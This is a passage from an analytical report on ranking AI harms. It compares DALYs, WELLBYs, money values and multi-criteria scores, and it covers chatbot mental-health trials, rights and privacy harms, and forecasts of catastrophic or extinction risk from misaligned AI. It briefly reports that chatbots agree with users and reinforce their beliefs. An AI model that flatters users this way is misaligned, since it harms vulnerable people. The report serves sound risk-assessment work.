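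*Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, September 2026) reviewed this literature and linked the use of chatbots for companionship and mental health support to "severe negative outcomes", including suicidal acts. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, reported the review under a headline that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. But the review has no new data, and its sentence on severe outcomes cites three papers, which are about emotional manipulation by companion apps, users' well-being, and whether language models can safely replace therapists.

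According to the review, AI amplifies existing vulnerabilities but doesn't directly cause mental illness. Chatbots tend to agree with users, who then trust them more and return with stronger versions of the same beliefs. Even when a chatbot only amplifies a vulnerability, a burden estimate should include any hospital admission that would not have happened without the chatbot.

### Trials of everyday use

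Random assignment helps separate a chatbot's effects from existing differences between the people who choose it, because chance decides who gets which chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. However, participants chose how long to chat, so people whose month was going badly may have chatted more. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but every group used a chatbot, so the fall could be due to the season.

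Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial, in which 2,028 people talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and eager to bond. The warmer versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations compared with the colder ones (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). People assigned to emotional topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those assigned to politics. A comparison with 1,506 people who had only one conversation suggests that the political chats helped and the emotional ones had no effect, but people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

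The warmer models made people more attached. For every 23 people who used a warmer model instead of a colder one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. Applied to 1.2 billion users, that rate would give 52 million people, but this pattern has no disability weight, and the trial found no overall loss of health from the warmer models.

An average effect near zero may reassure an individual user, but across all users it could still be large enough to change a ranking. Suppose that emotional health follows a bell curve and that the lowest 5% of people have mild depression, with a disability weight of about 0.15. If chatbots lowered everyone's score by 0.05 standard deviations, 5.54% would fall below the same threshold. Among 1.2 billion users, that is 6.4 million more people with depression, or about 960,000 YLD if it lasted a year. An equal shift upwards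 would prevent about 890,000 YLD. If a trial comparing chatbot use with no chatbot use found an average effect of zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, it could not rule out either result or anything in between.

Four weeks may also be too short for harm to develop. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier early use predicted heavier later use, which was associated with less time with other people and lower well-being. These indirect links were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, and early use had no significant direct link to later well-being. The second survey measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so lower well-being could have come before the heavier use and reduced social contact.

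### Chatbots designed to help

Trials of therapeutic chatbots report better results, though they test different products. Maurich Novelli and colleagues cite a national randomised trial in which Therabot, a chatbot that experts fine-tuned for mental health, reduced depression, anxiety and the risk of eating disorders. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial that aimed to recruit 220 adults, in which one chatbot session led to a lasting reduction in distress compared with filling in questionnaires alone.

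Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79. These are large changes, but the study had no control group, and many participants would have improved anyway because people often seek help when they feel worst. Some of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which develops mental health AI.

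In the randomised trial *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), the Flourish app seemed to help students mainly by strengthening their positive feelings. That gain would count in a DALY estimate only if it also prevented illness. Suppose instead that a therapy chatbot moved 100,000 people from moderate to mild depression for six months. With disability weights of 0.40 and 0.15, it would avert 100,000 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 12,500 YLD. This substantial benefit can't be credited to a general chatbot that nobody has tested as a treatment.

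### A study that could settle the sign

To find out whether chatbots do more harm than good, researchers need far more people than any trial has recruited. A standard approximation for an 80% chance of detecting an effect in one year is:

people needed in each group ≈ 15.7 / (annual rate × change²)

Here the change is a proportion, so 1% is 0.01. The admission rate in this table is an assumption.

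| Outcome | Change to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, 9 per 100,000 a year | 1% | 1.7 billion |
| Suicide, 9 per 100,000 a year | 10% | 17 million |
| Psychiatric admission, 500 per 100,000 a year | 1% | 31 million |
| Psychiatric admission, 500 per 100,000 a year | 10% | 310,000 |

OpenAI couldn't reliably detect a 1% change in suicides even if it randomised all its users. Hospital admissions are a more realistic outcome to measure, and they would also capture illness that doesn't end in death.

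Linking chatbot accounts to health records would show which chatbots patients had used before falling ill, so researchers would no longer have to rely on doctors' notes. The linked records alone would not rule out that illness leads to heavy use, but staggered product changes could. A company that plans to make its model flatter users less could release the new version to randomly chosen users first and to the rest six months later. If hospital admissions fell in the first group before the second, the new version would be the likely cause.

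The study most likely to settle the question would combine a staggered release with linked health records, analysed by independent epidemiologists. They would have to account for distress caused by the change of service itself. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* describes grief and withdrawal when a service disappears or gets worse, and Maurich Novelli and colleagues cite grief-like reactions when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. A safer model could therefore appear harmful in its first month. Following people for a year and analysing new users separately would help to distinguish the effects of the change from those of the new model.

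This design compares one version of a chatbot with another. Researchers could estimate the effect of having a chatbot at all by offering free subscriptions to randomly chosen non-users and following everyone's health records, whether or not they accept.

Companies have shared such data before. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and MIT registered their questions in advance and obtained participants' consent to analyse individual data. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that a new coalition of academics and campaigners agreed in October 2026 to build shared research infrastructure. The coalition will need the companies' cooperation, because only they know which model each user had and when.

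## Handle harms to rights, privacy and political institutions

Better studies could show how much illness chatbots cause or prevent. But many of the harms people fear from AI consist partly or wholly of losses that make nobody ill, and no health study can measure those. An assessor can separate the health part of a harm from the rest by asking what would remain if nobody's health suffered.

| Harm | Part that reaches health | Part that is bad in itself |
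|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | An oximeter misreads patients with darker skin, and doctors undertreat them | A hiring model rejects a qualified applicant because of her race, and she soon finds a better job |
| Loss of privacy | A data leak helps a violent man find his former wife | A stranger reads someone's chats with a therapy bot and never tells anyone |
| Disinformation | Parents believe a false claim about a vaccine, and children die of measles | A faked recording decides how people vote |
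| Concentrated political power | Rulers whom nobody can remove let hospitals decay | Citizens can't remove their rulers, even if the hospitals are excellent |

An analyst can leave the last column out, measure it in life satisfaction, price it, or give it a scale of its own.

### Trace only the health consequences

The simplest method is to count the DALYs from any illness or death that a harm causes and assign zero to its other effects. In a hypothetical example, one disinformation campaign persuades the parents of 50,000 children to refuse a vaccine. If one in 1,000 of those children dies with 84 years of life remaining, the loss is 50 × 84 = 4,200 YLL. Another campaign deceives five million voters with a faked recording and scores zero, unless the election changes health policy in a way that someone can estimate.

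Counting these harms only through their effects on health keeps every pathway on one scale and captures some of the damage from discrimination, but it can make a violation look like a benefit. If a government read everyone's private messages and prevented 100 suicides, the ranking would show only the healthy years gained. A ranking made this way should have "health burden" in its title and list the losses it omits.

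### Count life satisfaction in WELLBYs

The wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY) covers more. As Happier Lives Institute's *The WELLBY* explains, one WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, then estimate how the answers vary with events such as losing a job. They don't ask what the event did to people's satisfaction, because that question would draw too much attention to it. The loss is then:

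WELLBYs lost = people affected × points lost per person × years

The measured severity of unemployment depends on the choice of unit. In data from Germany after reunification, *The interplay of gender, social context, and long-term unemployment effects* links both short and long unemployment to lower life satisfaction, but only long unemployment to worse self-rated health. A short spell out of work can therefore reduce WELLBYs without adding DALYs.

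The 2021 *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal supplementary Green Book guidance* from HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, cites an estimate that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points (95% interval 0.38 to 0.53). The estimate controls for income and for physical and mental health, so it measures what people lose besides income and health. People don't seem to get used to being unemployed. *Do workers accumulate resources during continuous employment and lose them during unemployment* also reports a large drop in life satisfaction when people lose work, of 0.74 standard deviations, and a further drop of only 0.27 over ten years of continuous unemployment.

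Suppose, for illustration, that AI puts a million people out of work for one year, and that none of them becomes ill or dies as a result:

1,000,000 × 0.46 × 1 = 460,000 WELLBYs

To compare this with DALYs, an analyst needs to know how many points of life satisfaction a healthy year is worth. HM Treasury starts from the average score of people without health problems, about 8, and assumes that a life no better than death would score 1. One QALY is therefore worth 8 − 1 = 7 WELLBYs. *WELLBY-DALY conversions*, by Dupret and McGuire, lists this among the existing conversion methods. The same rate applies to DALYs if one DALY equals one QALY lost, which is roughly how *The hidden costs of Dutch dietary choices* treats them. The million years of unemployment then come to 460,000 / 7, or about 65,700 DALYs.

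| Illustrative pathway | DALYs | DALYs plus life satisfaction lost through unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| US data centre pollution in 2028 | 13,200–26,200 | 13,200–26,200 |
| A million people unemployed for a year, without illness or deaths | 0 | 65,700 |

Pollution ranks first in DALYs but falls to second, behind unemployment, when life satisfaction is included. This new order doesn't depend on the exact rate used to convert life satisfaction points to DALYs. A small British survey put the point at which life is no better than death at about 2, which makes a healthy year worth 6 points and the harm from unemployment 76,700 DALYs. *Quality adjusted life years based on health and consumption* describes a scale on which 2 is a life barely worth living and 10 a fully satisfactory one, which makes a year worth 8 points and the harm 57,500 DALYs. The ranking depends more on how many people lose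 their jobs. At 7 points to a year, pollution would return to first place if AI put fewer than about 200,000 people out of work, or fewer than about 400,000 at the high end of the pollution estimate.

Adding the same loss, 65,700, would also quadruple the estimate for young people who were not hired. That estimate was 21,900 YLL for a million 23-year-olds out of work for a year, about the same as for data centre pollution. The addition would raise the estimate for a million layoffs, 270,000 YLL, by only about a quarter.

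For a fair comparison, the pollution row should also include wellbeing losses. HM Treasury cites a loss of 0.147 points among people who live with daytime aircraft noise above 55 decibels. If 200,000 neighbours of data centres had the same loss, they would lose 29,400 WELLBYs a year, equivalent to 4,200 DALYs. That wouldn't change the order here, but it could if the totals were closer.

Switching units would probably move chatbots up the ranking too, if they cause depression at all. Dupret and McGuire cite a study in which the public gave moderate mobility problems and moderate mental health problems similar weight, although the mental health problems had ten times the effect on life satisfaction. Rethink Priorities describes a compromise that keeps the usual list of health states but weights them by their effect on satisfaction. This would better reflect the harm of depression, but it would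 still leave out the harm to a healthy person who lost a job.

All these conversions rest on little data. Pinsent (2024), in *Does a DALY approach underrate the badness of mental illness?*, advises against converting between health and wellbeing measures where possible, because each conversion adds significant uncertainty. Using the WELLBY also requires assuming that a step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a step from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same to everyone.

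A more basic weakness of WELLBYs for measuring harms to rights is that people can report a loss only if it affects how they feel, so secret surveillance doesn't reduce WELLBYs until somebody exposes it. HM Treasury warns that wellbeing data are poor at capturing things people value without using them, which would include the right to vote for someone who rarely votes. People under censorship might even report high satisfaction because they don't know what their government has done.

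### Convert everything to money

A third analyst might put a price on each loss. The analyst would multiply deaths by the VSL, leave lost wages as they are, and price everything else by willingness to pay, the most that people would pay to avoid the loss. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's rules for appraising public spending, ranks prices inferred from people's behaviour above prices stated in surveys. For privacy, researchers could compare the prices of two otherwise identical apps, one of which sells its users' data. The inference fails if customers don't know what a company can deduce from the data.

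Stated preferences can differ greatly from wellbeing estimates of the same loss. When a British water company valued sewage flooding outside a home, customers' stated preferences implied a value of £7,200 per property, while the effect on life satisfaction implied £16,375. This may be partly because the preference survey described a hypothetical risk, while the wellbeing data came from real floods.

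For a serious loss, the wording of the question matters even more. A person might be asked what they would pay to avoid the loss or what compensation would make them accept it. With *M* as annual income and *x* as the points of life satisfaction at stake for a year, HM Treasury's formulas give:

payment to avoid the loss = M × (1 − e^(−x/1.96))

compensation to accept it = M × (e^(x/1.96) − 1)

The 1.96 comes from a study of how satisfaction rises with income. A person with an illustrative income of £30,000 would pay about £6,300 to avoid a loss of 0.46 points and need about £7,900 to accept it. For a loss of 4 points, the figures are about £26,000 and £201,000. The gap widens because people can't pay more than they have, but the compensation they need has no upper limit. HM Treasury generally prefers the compensation figure, on the grounds that people have a right to their present situation.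 That seems the better choice for civil rights, but a ranking that used compensation for harms to rights and willingness to pay for harms from pollution would be biased towards rating harms to rights as more severe.

Converting through money values can also change the exchange rate between health and wellbeing. In 2019 prices, HM Treasury values a QALY at £70,158 and a WELLBY at £13,000, so a QALY is worth 5.4 WELLBYs instead of 7. The ratios differ because the WELLBY price is a rounded midpoint between two estimates, and only the lower one comes from dividing the QALY price by 7. Using these prices, the million years of unemployment would come to 85,200 DALYs instead of 65,700. Himmler, Stöckel and colleagues (2021) found in *The value of health* that the money value of a QALY derived from German wellbeing data depends on how researchers specify the model.

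Because richer people can pay more, the Green Book allows analysts to multiply a group's gains and losses by (national median income / group's median income)^1.3. A pound lost by a group with half the national median income then counts as about £2.46. This weighting can't put a monetary value on a free election, and the Green Book treats some effects, such as those on national security, as generally impossible to express in money.

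### Keep separate scales, with or without weights

Multi-criteria analysis gives each kind of loss its own scale. Analysts score every pathway from 0 to 100 on each criterion, a panel assigns weights to the criteria, and the analysts add the weighted scores. In this invented example, a score of 100 for health or rights means the largest loss of that kind on the list.

| Pathway | Healthy years lost | People wrongly refused benefits | Health score | Rights score | Total (60% health, 40% rights) |
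|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, a polluting data centre | 20,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Q, a faulty benefits algorithm | 2,000 | 5 million | 10 | 100 | 46 |

P ranks above Q until the analysts add a third pathway, R, which causes the loss of 100,000 healthy years and violates no rights. R gets the health score of 100, so P's health score falls to 20 and Q's to 2. P's total drops to 12 and Q's only to 41, so Q now ranks above P, although the harms from P and Q haven't changed.

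The order flips because the meaning of "60% health" depends on which harms are on the list. In the original table, the weights make one wrongful refusal equivalent to losing about one day of healthy life. After R is added, they make it equivalent to losing about five days. Panels can avoid this problem by stating the exchange rate directly, for example how many lost years of healthy life are as bad as five million refusals, and keeping it when the list changes. They then have to defend a number that was only implicit in the percentages.

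Some people would refuse to give a weight, and they may have a good reason, because the losses may be incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. Suppose a panellist can't say whether losing free elections in a small country is worse than 10,000 deaths. If the panellist thought the two equally bad, 10,001 deaths would have to be worse. Most panellists would still be unable to say, which suggests that they never thought the losses equal. A sceptic can reply that the panellist has an exchange rate but knows it only roughly. In either case, a single precise weight would misreport the panellist's view.

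Analysts who accept this can publish the columns side by side and rank two harms against each other only if no two columns put them in opposite orders. R then ranks above P, but Q can't be ranked against either. The Green Book similarly allows money totals for comparing ways to meet the same objective, but not for comparing proposals with different objectives, as a ranking of pollution against discrimination would do.

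### Should anyone trade rights against health?

Critics of a common unit can object that no number of healthy years justifies violating someone's rights. *Quantifying Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, gives a standard example in which killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, would provide organs for five hospital patients who will die without transplants. Killing him would increase the total number of healthy years, but few people would accept it, even if it saved 50 lives.

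Defenders reply that people already make such trades when they set budgets. A regulator that can afford only one team of inspectors and sends it to power plants has decided that checking hiring algorithms matters less, even if nobody wrote down a price. HM Treasury similarly argues that leaving deaths out of an appraisal would "effectively treat human safety as having zero value".

Analysts can also use the Green Book's switching value, the figure at which a decision would change, to show the trade-off without setting a price in advance. Suppose a rule against faked election recordings costs £50 million and brings health benefits worth £7 million. It breaks even if protecting the election is worth £43 million, or about 90p for each of 48 million voters. Ministers can decide whether protecting the election is worth at least that much without estimating its exact value.

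Billy's case is about whether to commit a violation, whereas the inspection budget is about which violations and deaths to prevent. A regulator could therefore refuse to authorise certain uses of AI, whatever their health benefits, and still use a ranking to divide its inspectors among the remaining harms.

### Formal definitions of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern handle Billy's case by measuring harm from a default, a level of wellbeing that a person can reasonably expect. If an action causes an outcome that would otherwise have been different, the harm to that person is:

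harm = the lower of (default, wellbeing in the alternative) − actual wellbeing

If the result is negative, the harm is zero. If the default is everyone's current state of health, killing Billy harms him, but leaving him alone harms nobody because the patients were already dying.

Rights enter the calculation through the default, the level against which harm is measured. Suppose a benefits algorithm refuses a claim, which leaves the claimant at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, when approval would have meant 0.9. If the law entitles the claimant to support worth 0.7, the default is 0.7 and the harm is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Without any entitlement, the default might be 0.4 and the harm zero, although the refusal still leaves the claimant 0.5 worse off than approval would have. Whoever sets the default therefore largely determines how much harm is counted. If a company persuaded regulators to expect no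 privacy online, for example, most of the privacy harms it causes would no longer count.

The formal definition can also separate cases that a DALY total treats as equal. Suppose two treatments for a deadly disease each leave 20% of patients dead. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Doctors prefer Treatment 1. Under the formal definition, Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% it kills, while Treatment 1 harms only those who die and would have survived with Treatment 2. That is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients if the two treatments' effects are independent. Another definition, which compares each treatment only with no treatment, counts 0% of patients as harmed by Treatment 1 and 10% by Treatment 2. *Quantifying Harm* objects that this definition would find no harm even if a doctor refused to treat anyone.

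Adding up harms across people doesn't show who bears them. One proposed solution is to add a fixed penalty to the total if an identifiable group's average harm exceeds the population's by more than a set margin. Suppose a policy in a city of 100,000 harms 1,000 people by one unit each, an average of 0.01 across the city. If all 1,000 live in one district of 5,000, the district's average is 0.2. With a margin of 0.1 and a penalty of 500, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Someone has to choose the groups, the margin and the penalty. Because the penalty is fixed, a policy that singles out three groups gets the same penalty as a policy that singles out one.

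Beckers, Chockler and Halpern also allow analysts to adjust probabilities to match how people respond to risk. People tend to ignore the small chance of dying on an ordinary drive and to exaggerate an equally small chance of dying from something new and frightening. Such adjustments may explain public attitudes, but they would be a poor basis for ranking AI harms against older ones. They would make a death from a familiar cause count for less than an equally likely death from AI, only because AI is new.

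### Possible harm to AI systems

If AI systems can be harmed, none of the four methods can yet measure how much. DALYs count only humans, and a language model has neither a life expectancy nor a disability weight. WELLBYs depend on self-reports, but a model trained on human writing can produce a satisfaction score whether or not it feels anything. Willingness to pay would measure only how much humans care about that harm.

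The Delphi panel ran into the same problem when it rated AI welfare. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts were instructed to adapt the rubric's column for human and civil rights, and that several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than a judgement about how much the risk matters.

The formal definition in *Quantifying Harm* can apply to non-human victims, but it requires a measure of how well the victim is doing and a default to compare it with. There is no agreed way to determine either for an AI system. Analysts can give AI welfare its own column and mark it "not estimated" rather than enter a zero, which would imply that they had measured the harm and found none.

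## Include catastrophes and other tail risks

An engineered pandemic or a takeover by misaligned AI would cause no harm in an ordinary year, but if one happened, it could kill more people than all the other AI pathways combined. These are tail risks, unlikely outcomes so severe that they can account for most of the expected burden. Leaving them out of a ranking amounts to setting their probability at zero, while including them requires an estimate of that probability.

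### How burden studies count disasters

The GBD estimates what has already happened. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* presents its latest round, which covers each year from 1990 to 2023. For most causes, analysts fit models that smooth the data over time, which suits heart disease because its death rate changes gradually.

Smoothing the data would blur the sudden rise in deaths from a war or an earthquake, so the GBD treats these events as "fatal discontinuities". *Global, regional, and national age-sex-specific mortality for 282 causes of death* defines them as spikes of more than 25 deaths, or more than one death per million people, in one place and year. *Global, regional, and national age-sex-specific mortality and life expectancy, 1950–2017* explains that analysts estimate these deaths separately to keep them from distorting long-term trends. The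 analysts then add the deaths to the totals. The 2015 round took death counts from databases of disasters and armed conflicts, and where sources gave a high and a low count, analysts used both to set the uncertainty interval (*Global, regional, and national life expectancy, all-cause mortality, and cause-specific mortality*).

These methods measure past disasters, not the chance of future ones. *Global burden of 288 causes of death and life expectancy decomposition* attributes 4.80 million deaths to COVID-19 in 2020 and 7.89 million in 2021. That averages about 400,000 deaths a year from 1990 to 2021, but the average from 1990 to 2019 would be zero. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 71% chance (0.99³⁴) of not happening in the 34 years that the Global Burden of Disease study covers. Human extinction can't appear in any such record because no one would be alive to compile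 it.

### The expected burden of extinction

This illustrative calculation assumes that AI kills all 8.2 billion people alive and that each had 50 years left:

8.2 billion × 50 = 410 billion DALYs, or about 4 × 10¹¹

That is 146 times the world's total burden in 2023. The annual probability of extinction at which the expected burden equals the 270,000 DALYs estimated for a million layoffs is:

270,000 / 410 billion = about 7 in 10 million

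| Burden to match | DALYs a year | Annual chance of extinction with the same expected burden |
|---|---|---|
| US data centre pollution in 2028 | 13,200–26,200 | 1 in 31 million to 1 in 16 million |
| One million layoffs | 270,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Diabetes worldwide | 90.2 million | 1 in 4,500 |

An analyst who puts the annual chance of extinction at one in 100,000 will rank it 15 times above the layoffs. Another who puts it at one in 100 million will rank it 66 times below them. Better data on layoffs would not settle the order, because the full statistical range of the layoff estimate moves the break-even probability by a factor of only 33, while the two analysts' probabilities differ by a factor of 1,000. No experiment or death register can show which analyst is closer to the truth.

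### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have estimated these risks anyway. A 2022 tournament asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, about threats to humanity. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

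Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked specifically about AI in May and June 2026. The question was whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Respondents answered for a world of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and for one of rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

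| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The probabilities for 2030 are far below those in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which set a much lower threshold for catastrophe.

The forecasts for 2030 can be converted into an illustrative expected burden. If the catastrophe killed exactly 10% of humanity, or 820 million people with 50 years left each, the loss would be 41 billion DALYs. With the risk spread evenly over four and a half years, the 0.08% chance under slow progress comes to about 7 million DALYs a year, which is 27 times the burden of a million layoffs. The 1% chance under rapid progress comes to about 91 million DALYs a year, which is about equal to the burden of diabetes worldwide.

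Using medians makes these totals look more certain than they are. Suppose nine forecasters say 0.01% and the tenth says 10%. The median is 0.01%, but the mean is about 1%, a hundred times higher, and it comes almost entirely from one person. An analyst therefore has to decide how much to trust the highest forecast.

Researchers can't check these forecasts the way they check weather forecasts. They would need thousands of comparable predictions with known outcomes to distinguish a forecaster who correctly says "one in 1,000" from one who should have said one in 10,000. The superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions. Debate hasn't brought the estimates together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which people worried about AI and sceptics looked for questions whose answers, available by 2030,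 would change their minds. The two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by roughly 20 percentage points, and they expected one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by about one point. They were closer on whether AI would have severe negative effects within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

Forecasters also disagree about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. If progress is rapid, the median expert in the 2026 survey expects a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. Some respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If they are right, an analyst who lists engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI in separate rows will count many of the same deaths more than once.

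### Assessments without a single probability

In 2022, the US Congress asked for an assessment of global catastrophic risks, which Willis, Narayanan and colleagues at the research organisation RAND carried out in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). They could estimate the annual probability of a supervolcano eruption, 6.7 in 100,000, because eruptions leave deposits that geologists can date. They gave no figure for an AI-enabled catastrophe, calling its likelihood "deeply uncertain", which means that experts cannot agree on the causal model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. Nuclear war falls between these two cases because its direct effects are well understood, but estimates of its probability this century range from negligible to more than 80%.

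*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that AI poses a more basic problem, because nobody can list all the possible events, let alone assign them probabilities. It recommends constructing disaster scenarios systematically before trying to quantify them. A list of separate events would miss how they interact. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how disinformation, cyberattacks, cheaper weapons and concentrated wealth could each make the others worse until together they cause a catastrophe. In that case, some of the burden from tail risks would come from pathways that look modest on their own.

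*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET brief (Lohn, 2026), proposes replacing a single probability with two numbers, belief and plausibility. In its example, someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, the share that the evidence supports. The plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden sides could have stars. A forecaster who had to give one number might say 1/3, which would conceal that half the die is unknown. For AI extinction the gap would be wide, and multiplying both numbers by 410 billion DALYs would give a range that probably includes every other pathway in the ranking.

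### How a heavy tail controls the average

Extinction is only the far end of a range of disasters. For many kinds of disaster, large events are rarer than small ones but not nearly rare enough to ignore, and a Pareto law describes this pattern. Without an upper limit, it is:

P(at least x deaths) = (minimum / x)^α

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. With an exponent of 0.5, a disaster 100 times larger is only ten times rarer.

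The next table is illustrative. Every disaster in it kills at least 1,000 people, and the cap is the most people one disaster can kill.

| Exponent | Cap | Median deaths | 95th percentile | Mean deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 billion | 4,000 | 395,000 | 2.8 million |
| 0.5 | 80 million | 4,000 | 351,000 | 283,000 |
| 1 | 8 billion | 2,000 | 20,000 | 15,900 |

In the top row, half of all disasters kill fewer than about 4,000 people, but the mean is about 700 times higher. Only about one disaster in 1,500 kills more than a billion people, yet these account for 65% of the mean. Lowering the cap to 80 million deaths cuts the mean by a factor of ten and hardly changes the median. With an exponent of 0.5, the mean is the square root of the product of the minimum and the cap, so even an analyst who has recorded thousands of disasters has to guess the largest possible death toll to estimate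 the mean.

Even a long record of disasters can easily understate the average death toll. If an analyst collected 1,000 disasters from the top row's distribution, there would be a 52% chance that none had killed more than a billion people. The average in such a record would typically be a million deaths or less, about a third of the true mean, and the analyst would see nothing wrong with the data.

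### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Without a cap, the mean can be infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman included a result of this kind, known as the dismal theorem, in a 2009 paper on climate change. The argument starts with uncertain economic growth. If people knew how variable growth was, they could describe its possible values with a bell curve, on which the chance of a collapse falls extremely fast as its size increases. But they have to estimate the variability from limited data, and accounting for this added uncertainty replaces the bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution.

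Money also becomes more valuable as people get poorer. In a common version of the model, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/c², where c is consumption, so it is worth 10,000 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to 1% of its present level. Economists calculate the expected value of an extra future dollar by multiplying its value in each outcome by that outcome's probability and adding the results. In the heavy tail, the values grow faster than the probabilities shrink, so the sum is infinite. Taken literally, this result means society should make almost any sacrifice today to have slightly more in the worst case. More data makes the tail thinner, but the sum remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

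William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem depends on special assumptions, above all that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The same reasoning would require unlimited spending on any hazard with a tiny chance of destroying everything, such as an asteroid. Robert Pindyck added that once economists limit the value of an extra dollar, heavy tails are no longer special, and a thin-tailed risk can justify just as much spending. Weitzman had avoided an infinite result by setting a minimum level of consumption, but conceded that the answer then depends heavily on the minimum chosen.

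The loss to people now alive can't exceed about 410 billion DALYs, so the theorem does not apply to it. That limit depends on the decision not to count anyone born later.

### Models that price the risk

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, asks what a purely selfish population would pay to reduce its own chance of dying. The best level of spending, as a ratio to consumption, is the product of three factors:

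spending / consumption = effectiveness of spending × risk of extinction × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. Jones assumes a cautious effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk, and a VSL of $10 million, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%. In the full model, a 1% risk materialises after ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable portion. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones estimates that the US gave up about 4% of GDP to limit COVID-19, which posed a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

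The result depends heavily on the assumed extinction risk. At 0.5% instead of 1%, optimal spending falls to 8.3% of GDP, and at 0.1% it is zero, because the lives saved no longer justify the first dollar. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but was zero in a third of the runs. The simulations drew the extinction risk evenly from 0% to 2%, so only one run in 20 had a risk below 0.1%. Sceptics who put the risk at one in a million would object that this range gives their view almost no weight. Others would find the range too low, since Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

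Rethink Priorities (2023) compared projects that reduce existential risk with buying malaria nets, counting only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. The nets avert about 19 DALYs per $1,000. A project to reduce existential risk does ten times better if $1 billion lowers the risk by about 1.5 hundredths of a percentage point. A rough illustrative check, using 8.2 billion people over 150 years, gives a similar figure:

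0.00015 × 8.2 billion × 150 = about 185 million DALYs per $1 billion, or 185 per $1,000

The comparison therefore depends on how much risk $1 billion can remove, which nobody has observed. The study's twelve hypothetical projects would avert between 13 and 67,125 DALYs per $1,000, though Rethink Priorities considers the highest figures implausible.

Rethink Priorities' cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a related tool, lets users enter a range for each assumption and then draws 150,000 random combinations. When users allow for a long future, the average for existential risk projects swings between positive and negative from one run to the next, and settles only after billions of draws. For example, a hypothetical project might have a two in a million chance of preventing an enormous loss and a one in a million chance of causing an equally large one. The project is clearly beneficial on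 average, but about 64% of runs with 150,000 draws would contain neither event, and many of the rest would contain only the harmful one.

The model also draws each assumption independently, so it leaves out correlations between them, and more computing power would not correct this. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads fast, their expected value could become hugely negative.

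### Future people and distant years

Extinction is a far larger loss if we also count people who would have been born later. The next table, again illustrative, shows the loss in billions of healthy years for a constant population of 8.2 billion, with and without discounting.

| Who counts | No discounting | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, 50 years each | 410 | 323 | 212 |
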